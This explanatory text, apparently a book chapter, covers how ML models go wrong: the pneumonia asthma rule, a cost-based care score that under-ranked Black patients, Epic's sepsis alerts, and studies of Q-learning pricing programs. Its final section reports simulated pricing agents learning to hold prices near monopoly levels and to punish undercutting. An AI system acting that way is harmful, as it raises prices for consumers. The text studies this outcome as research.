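In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers tested whether learned models could identify pneumonia patients who were safe to treat at home. Hospital treatment cost 18 to 28 times as much as home treatment, according to *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). One of the project's data sets covered 14,199 adults in hospital with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died.

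Some of the models consisted of rules that a person can read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program also produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than those without.

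Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the recorded patients correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017) adds in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

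Asthma therefore made the illness more dangerous, but it also led doctors to give treatment that made death less likely. The record contains only the combined result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatic patients die if sent home, 5% die if treated in intensive care, and 10% of other patients die. If doctors send every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the record shows a death rate of 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for everyone else. A model that learns these rates will predict deaths accurately as long as doctors keep treating asthmatic patients this way. But if a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because their predicted risk is 5%, 20% of them will die because they no longer receive intensive care.

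The labels correctly recorded whether each patient had died or survived. However, the designers needed to know how each patient would have fared at home, which nobody can observe for a patient who stayed in hospital. Here, using the model would itself cause the distribution shift. Ambrosino and colleagues recognised the general problem. They state that their method assumes low-risk hospital patients would do no worse at home, and they planned to check this with data that included patients treated at home.

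### Why the researchers rejected the neural network

The project was working towards a clinical trial, and neural networks were a strong candidate because they were the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks had an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like the spam filter described earlier. On the data set of 14,199 patients, the networks led by only about 0.02.

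The researchers assumed that if the rule-learning program had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks had too. They could have fixed this by, for example, retraining the networks without asthmatic patients or relabelling those patients as deaths. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, in which case a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight from negative to positive.

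This decision may have reduced accuracy by less than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Cooper and colleagues report the same comparison in more detail, using 1,601 patients for training and 686 for testing. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on half of the training set but 0.774 when trained on all of it, possibly because of how it selected its variables. A rule-based model scored 0.851, which was not statistically significantly different from the best network's 0.863.

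### A model that experts can edit

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the 14,199 patients with a more flexible kind of readable model, called a generalised additive model with interactions. If p is the predicted chance of death, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The left side is the log-odds of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. In logistic regression these curves have to be straight lines, but here training can give them any shape. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and experts can view it as a heat map. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. Its AUROC was 0.8576, compared with 0.8432 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, reports that the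 pneumonia model was as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s.

The asthma term again lowered the risk, but this time anyone could see that on the term's graph. If a patient's other terms give a 10% risk of death (log-odds of about −2.2) and the asthma term subtracts 0.3, the predicted risk falls to 7.6%. An expert who deletes the term returns the prediction to 10%, and one who redraws it to add 0.3 raises the prediction to 13%. The designers centre each term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

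The 1990s researchers had considered removing asthma from the data and retraining the networks, but Caruana insists that suspect features must stay in the model. When designers remove a feature, the terms for features correlated with it can change. The pneumonia data also included wheezing, for instance, so a model trained without asthma might treat wheezing as protective instead. The mistake would then be harder to recognise.

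Whether the term needs editing depends on who uses the model. Caruana points out that the unedited version suits a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to predict outcomes under the usual care. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs a different prediction.

### What a reader can miss

The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The researchers in the 1990s had missed both problems, even though some of their models were readable.

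People tend to question a term in a model only when it looks wrong. Suppose an illness doubles the odds of death for patients at home, but patients in the record received extra hospital care, so their odds rose by only 20%. The term's graph still slopes in the expected direction, so a doctor would probably accept it, and the model would underestimate the danger of sending these patients home.

Large models are also harder to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it had more than 4,000 terms. They accept that experts can't examine so many carefully, and recommend sorting them by importance. Sorting works better for explaining one patient's prediction, because usually fewer than 100 terms matter to it. But when terms are sorted by their effect on overall accuracy, one that harms a small group of patients could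 be far down the list.

Someone who spots a bad term still has to decide what to replace it with. The pneumonia data can't show how much asthma raises the risk for patients treated at home, and Caruana notes that collecting the right data would be unethical, since doctors would have to withhold care from people who need it. The new value therefore rests on medical judgement.

Readable models are still worth using as a check before release. The asthma rule looked absurd to anyone who knew medicine, and finding it required no new patients. But the same inspection probably would not have revealed the flaw in the care-management score.

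### A score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial scores to choose patients. Industry estimates suggest that such scores cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, audited one of the most widely used of these scores.

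The score predicted a patient's total medical costs for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. The developer had excluded race from the inputs. Health systems treated the predicted cost as a measure of need, which seems reasonable because sicker people generally receive more care. For the same reason, a readable version of the model would mostly have contained sensible terms, such as ones that raised the score for serious diagnoses.

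Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

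The reason was that less money had been spent on Black patients' care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point out that insured people can still lack transport or time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of the health system can reduce the care people get. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

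To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That increase is larger than a hospital should expect from a new score. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real score would have to predict. The researchers also trained three models of their own, each on a different label, and examined the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

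| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. That group then accounted for less of the total spending but more of the illness.

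Doctors did little to correct the score. The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers report that this difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

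### Why the accuracy figures looked fine

A held-out test uses the same kind of label as training, so it can't reveal that the label is wrong for the decision.

Ambrosino and colleagues had already seen that accuracy was an unsuitable measure for pneumonia. In their test on 4,352 patients, the version with the highest accuracy, 89.9%, classed nearly everyone as low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. They instead wanted a death rate of about 1% among low-risk patients, which one version achieved, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 patients it classed as low risk. But these patients had been treated in hospital, so if an asthmatic patient survived because of intensive care, "low risk" still counted as a correct prediction. Correcting an asthma term would probably lower a model's test score, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients.

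The same assumption affected the best network of Cooper and colleagues. The network recommended home treatment for 394 test patients, of whom 5 (1.3%) died or had another very serious outcome. However, 132 of the 394 had actually been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. Doctors had sent only 280 patients home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had such an outcome. On these figures, the network seems to match the doctors while admitting fewer people, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that it could save almost $1.5 billion a year. They state the assumption and call the results preliminary.

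More data of the same kind would not have helped. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents a simpler risk rule based on the same 14,199 patients. Its developers checked it on 38,039 other hospital patients, and on a group of 2,287 that included people treated at home. The smaller group is better evidence about home treatment, but doctors had presumably sent home the patients they thought safest. A controlled trial avoids this problem. Cooper and colleagues cite one with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which showing doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

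The care-management score also passed the usual test. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The objective itself was wrong, in Amodei and colleagues' terms, because a score that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would still have ranked a Black patient below an equally sick white patient whose care cost more.

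Standard fairness tests can have the same weakness. A score passes one of them, calibration, if people with the same score have the same outcome whatever group they belong to. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a model can pass this test while preserving a bias already in the outcome. The cost score was roughly calibrated for spending but not for health. The researchers who studied it discovered this because they could compare the score with diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely get such data together with a commercial score's predictions.

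### Choosing another label

The developer chose to predict cost because insurers already record it for every patient, the programmes are partly meant to save money, and the rest of the industry did the same. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care programmes mainly prevent medical crises and can increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore fit the programmes' purpose better, even for a health system that mainly wants to save money.

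Counting chronic conditions is also flawed, because the count misses any condition that nobody has diagnosed. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that recorded diagnoses can depend on clinicians' judgement and local resources as well as disease. In Obermeyer's sample, Black patients had more emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits than white patients, so they may have had fewer chances to get a routine diagnosis. If so, the new label would still underestimate their needs, and the real health gap would be larger than the audit found. A simple count also gives mild and severe conditions the same weight.

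Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Some of the sickest patients may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference, although health systems assume that the sickest will benefit most. Measuring benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a trial. Until someone does that, illness is a better proxy than total cost if the aim is to help people who need care.

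A different label could have removed part of the problem for pneumonia too. Cooper and colleagues counted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes, along with death. With that label, an asthmatic patient who survived respiratory failure in intensive care would no longer count as a success for the "low risk" class, but one whom doctors sent there as a precaution and who had no complications still would. Changing the label also doesn't fix inputs that reflect doctors' decisions, such as the antibiotic orders that a sepsis model used as predictors.

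After the audit, the developer of the care-management score repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019 they were working on a version that the developer could release, and the researchers were not being paid for the work.

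That result shows that the developer could fix most of the measured bias, but not that health systems adopted the new version or that competitors changed theirs. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, returned to the cost example to test AEquity, a tool for detecting biased labels. It compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as labels, using 1,024 patient records split equally between Black and white patients. It reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The study used publicly available data, so it doesn't show whether the scores now on sale still predict cost, but a hospital could run a similar check on its own records before buying one.

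## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Treatment with antibiotics and fluids should start early, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a program to warn them, the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed two thirds of cases.

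The first version was a penalised logistic regression. Its training penalised large weights, which makes a formula less likely to fit accidents in the data. Epic trained it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three sites, as Aquino reports in *CAP Today*. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. A lower threshold produces more alerts, and a higher one may miss patients (MedCity News, 2021).

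Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital and got 0.63.

### The arithmetic of alerts

At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of those without it (its specificity). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and that 6.6% of admissions involved sepsis. The NHLBI, a US government research institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The other counts below are calculated from these numbers, with the false alerts estimated from the rounded specificity.

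| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,104 | 6,947 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,799 | 31,508 |
| All admissions | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 843 / 6,947, or about 12%. The same result comes from the rates alone:

0.33 × 0.066 / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 0.12.

Doctors would therefore need to evaluate about 8 flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15, but doctors would need to evaluate that many if they picked patients at random, so 8 fits the other figures better.

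Most of the alerts are false because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1. Even if the model caught every case, only 29% of its alerts would be correct at the same specificity. Kamran, whose study is discussed below, cites a positive predictive value of 60% as a reasonable target. To reach it while still catching 843 cases, the model would have to cut its false alerts from about 6,100 to about 560, which would require a specificity of 98.4%.

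The problem is worse for rarer conditions. In October 2026, TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reported on a test of a separate model for children, which Nationwide Children's Hospital developed and Epic offers to its customers. Only 189 of 166,943 emergency visits involved sepsis. The model caught 36% of them, and 3% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 1 in 75 visits without sepsis. Epic replied that the test and the model defined sepsis differently, and that each hospital adjusts the model for its own patients.

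### Alert fatigue

Staff who keep checking patients and finding no sepsis may develop alert fatigue and start to dismiss alerts without checking, including correct ones. Alerts about patients whom doctors are already treating can also cause alert fatigue, because they give staff nothing to do. Saint Louis University Hospital previously used a simpler sepsis alert that nearly every arriving patient set off, and a doctor there told Aquino that "Everybody got pop-up fatigue."

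The figure of 8 patients per case applies if staff respond only to the first alert for each patient and count sepsis at any later point in the stay as a success. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who re-evaluated patients at every high score would need 109 evaluations to find one who developed sepsis within four hours.

Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed, 60% still received antibiotics in time. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that only 7% of the patients with sepsis were people whom the model flagged and clinicians had missed. That is about 180 patients, or one for every 34 false alerts. They are the best argument for the alert, since prompt treatment might have saved some of them. But about 680 other patients with sepsis had neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

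### Alerts that followed the doctors

Epic's figures and Michigan's differ partly because they measure different things. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher, said that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was of little use to patients. A test with the same labels could not have revealed the problem, as was also true of the care-management score that predicted spending.

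The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the doctor then gets an alert about a patient already receiving treatment. In a test on old records, that alert can count as a success.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. They used 77,582 Michigan admissions, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They looked for the first order suggesting that a doctor was considering sepsis, such as one for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then tested the model three times, using fewer of its scores each time.

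| Scores included | AUROC | Cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model's alerts were correct 5% of the time, no better than picking patients at random.

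The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is partly due to the model copying doctors and partly due to earlier scores being based on less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and medical history but no doctors' orders. Its performance fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so lack of data could explain more than half of the Epic model's drop. The method may also have understated both models' performance, because it judged each patient by their highest score. A patient whom doctors treat within hours has only a few scores, while someone who stays for days without sepsis has hundreds, and one of those may be high by chance. These points matter more for explaining the fall than for judging the alert's usefulness, since a hospital buys it to get a warning before its doctors act.

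Alerts were also poorly timed in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied the first version in two emergency departments during 2023 (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Among patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, the alert came after onset half the time, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

### Differences between hospitals

The model's accuracy also varied across nine hospitals in one network, with an AUROC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of admissions involved sepsis, and 0.72 at the two where under 5% did. The higher rate of sepsis can't explain this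 by itself, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common a disease is. A more likely reason is that hospitals with more sepsis also have many very ill patients without it, who are hard to tell apart from those who have it.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. None of the 11 results reached the bottom of Epic's reported range. The evidence is narrower than one would expect from a total of 922,754 patients, because nine results come from a single study and the two from Michigan cover overlapping dates at the same hospital. The results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

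Epic replied that the meta-analysis mostly covered the company's first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients, as TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported in April 2026.

### The second version

Epic released this newer model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the trees before it. Epic replaced the old labels with a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires signs of a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function. A hospital can also tune the model by retraining it on data from the hospital's own past patients.

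The largest test of the alert is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Four American health systems tuned the second version of the model before switching it on. Staff then saw its alerts, while the first version kept scoring the same patients with its output hidden from everyone. The study covered 227,091 hospital encounters, of which 3.3% involved sepsis.

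The second version did better at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the researchers set each model's threshold to catch 60% of cases, the second version's positive predictive value was 0.13 to 0.26 and the first version's was 0.07 to 0.14.

Running the old model alongside the new one made the comparison fair. Comparing the new model's 0.92 with the 0.63 from 2021 would have overstated the improvement, because the old model reached 0.84 at one of the four sites. It probably scored higher partly because the 2026 study included people who visited an emergency department and went home within hours. Few of them have sepsis and most are easy to rank as low risk, so including them raises the AUROC, much as pooling two hospitals did for the X-ray classifier.

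*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) supports this explanation. In it, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a tuned copy of the second version on 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts health system. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis.

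### Thresholds and local testing

The results of Wong and colleagues differed widely between the four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

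If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and Emory would have had many more false alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. As with the X-ray classifiers, each hospital has to set the threshold using data from its own patients, even after tuning the model. A hospital also can't judge the alert by AUROC alone. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

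The last row of the table shows patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals not to use the model's scores for these patients, so the researchers excluded them. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. A hospital that takes longer to run blood tests will have more patients for whom the model gives no usable warning.

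These differences are good evidence for local testing, but they don't show how much local tuning helped. Epic also changed the type of model and the labels, and all four health systems tuned the new version, so Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy for comparison. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran an untuned copy silently at three hospitals near Boston and got an AUROC of 0.86. That suggests much of the improvement came without tuning, although a different mix of patients could also have produced a high score.

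Epic told the researchers that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### False alerts from the second version

A sepsis alert can have an AUROC of 0.86 and still produce many false alerts. Tuttle and colleagues got that figure by judging each patient only by their highest score. They then counted scores throughout the stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse receiving alerts needs to know. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

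The tuned copies did better on similar measures. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, though the two teams' methods differ too much for tuning to explain the whole gap. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. Over a whole hospital stay, the number fell to between 4 and 8, so the score may be better suited to putting patients on a watch list than to interrupting staff.

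Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. In the four-site study, muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but left most of the remaining ones false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, the alert's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert for a patient silenced a later correct one.

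### How early a warning is early enough

The second version seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, but no drop when they did the same for antibiotics or blood cultures. Both results are far better than the first version's 0.47, although that figure came from different patients and a different definition of sepsis. The second version's inputs still include medication that patients have received.

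The labels also still depend on doctors' decisions, because Sepsis-3 relies on orders for cultures and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. A patient whose sepsis nobody treats doesn't count as a case, so the test can't show whether the model finds such patients. An alert could even be counted as correct because it prompted a doctor to place the orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch. Dutta and colleagues avoided the risk by hiding the scores from staff.

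Measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same patients and the same scores, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

A correct warning may come late even if it precedes Sepsis-3 onset. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey that gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose 7 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the median warning from the second version came 1.9 hours before onset. If the clinicians' answers are a guide, a typical correct alert there would arrive about five hours after treatment should have begun.

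### Whether patients benefit

These accuracy figures do not measure whether the alert helps patients. An alert could be fairly inaccurate and still save lives by speeding up treatment for a few people. Even an accurate alert could achieve nothing if staff ignore it or have already acted.

A small randomised trial, published in 2021 before the second version existed, found some benefit. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes how an emergency department showed Epic's alerts to the staff treating some patients and silenced them for others. The final analysis covered 598 patients with sepsis. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days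 alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that neither deaths in hospital nor length of stay differed significantly.

The alerts in this trial also went to pharmacists, who could help get the antibiotics to the patient. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra staff involved, and a hospital that only switched on a pop-up might not get that part of the benefit. Because everyone in the analysis had sepsis, the trial also did not measure any harm from false alerts to other patients.

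Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, report a larger effect at one centre, where the odds of dying from sepsis were 44% lower after it began using the score. But they compared patients before and after the change, so other improvements in care could have contributed, and they call the study hypothesis-generating. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts in general, but Epic's alert may not have the same effect.

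Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the second version's effect on deaths or other outcomes. Both versions scored every patient, and staff at all four health systems saw the new alerts, so there was no comparison group without them. To measure the effect, hospitals would have to silence the alerts for a random group of patients, as the emergency department did in the earlier trial.

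## Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

A seller's profit from a pricing program depends on what its rival charges, whereas a hospital can test a sepsis alert without considering which alerts other hospitals use. If the rival also uses a learning program, each program learns in a market that the other keeps changing. In simulations, two such programs have settled on prices well above the competitive level, although nobody told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate.

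### A market with two sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 each to supply. In every period, both sellers choose their prices at the same moment. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

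where the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The seller's profit is its sales times p₁ − 1.

When both sellers charge about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and here it is the competitive outcome. The sellers' combined profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, the price a monopolist who owned both would set. Each seller earns about 0.223 a period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

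High prices are hard to maintain because a seller that undercuts its rival earns more at first. If both sellers charge 1.93 and one drops to 1.66, its profit for that period rises to about 0.41 and its rival's falls to about 0.20. A high price can last only if something deters the sellers from undercutting, such as the prospect that the rival will cut its price too.

### How Q-learning works

The sellers used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program keeps a table of estimated values. Each row was a situation, defined by the pair of prices from the previous period, and each column was an action, one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. The table therefore had 225 rows and 15 columns. The number in each cell, Q(s, a), is the estimated total discounted profit from charging price a in situation s and choosing the best prices afterwards.

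After each period, the program updates only the cell for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × highest Q in the next row].

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. In their main experiment, Calvano and colleagues used α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last time, and one program's estimate for cutting to 1.66 is 6.00. It tries the cut and earns 0.41. The highest value in the row for the new situation is 5.50. (Both estimates are invented.) The updated value is

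0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.50) ≈ 5.95.

The estimate fell, even though the cut earned more than leaving the price alone would have, because the next row had a low value. That value depends on what happened after earlier price cuts. If the rival usually reacts by cutting its own price, the table's estimates gradually come to reflect the profit lost to that reaction.

The program also has to try prices that look bad, or it would never correct a mistaken estimate. In period t, it picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest value. With β = 0.000004, the setting in the main experiment, 67% of choices are random after 100,000 periods and fewer than 2% after a million.

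### What the two programs learned

Each program had its own table and knew nothing about demand or its rival's method. Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods, and they repeated this 1,000 times. They measured the result by the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

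which is 0 for perfect competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The average was 0.85, or a profit of about 0.32 a period. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of α and β. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

The programs could have learned to sustain high prices, or they could have simply not learned that undercutting was profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to whatever would earn it the most in that period, and then let both follow their tables. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by dropping to about 1.54, and the first program also kept its price low in that period. The two then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

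Programs that could not use such a strategy priced much more competitively. Those with no memory of past prices, which couldn't react to a cut, had profit gains only slightly above what rounding to the 15 available prices would produce. When the researchers lowered γ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the profit gain fell to 0.16. They found that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. They argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point.

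### Punishment or incomplete learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and got similar results. The average price was about 1.78, corresponding to a profit gain of about 0.87, and a one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival lowered its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after a cut. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Pairs of random, untrained tables also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though more slowly. A return to the old price after a cut is therefore weak evidence that a program was punishing the cut.

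They also calculated the best possible plan against each program's frozen table, which on average earned 17.5% more than the partner's learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average loss of 0.2% from imperfect play, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that figure as covering a single price change in situations that arise in normal play. A longer plan can move the market into situations the programs seldom visited late in training, where their tables are less reliable. In five pairs trained until their strategies settled, as in the original experiment, the best plan still earned 10.4% more.

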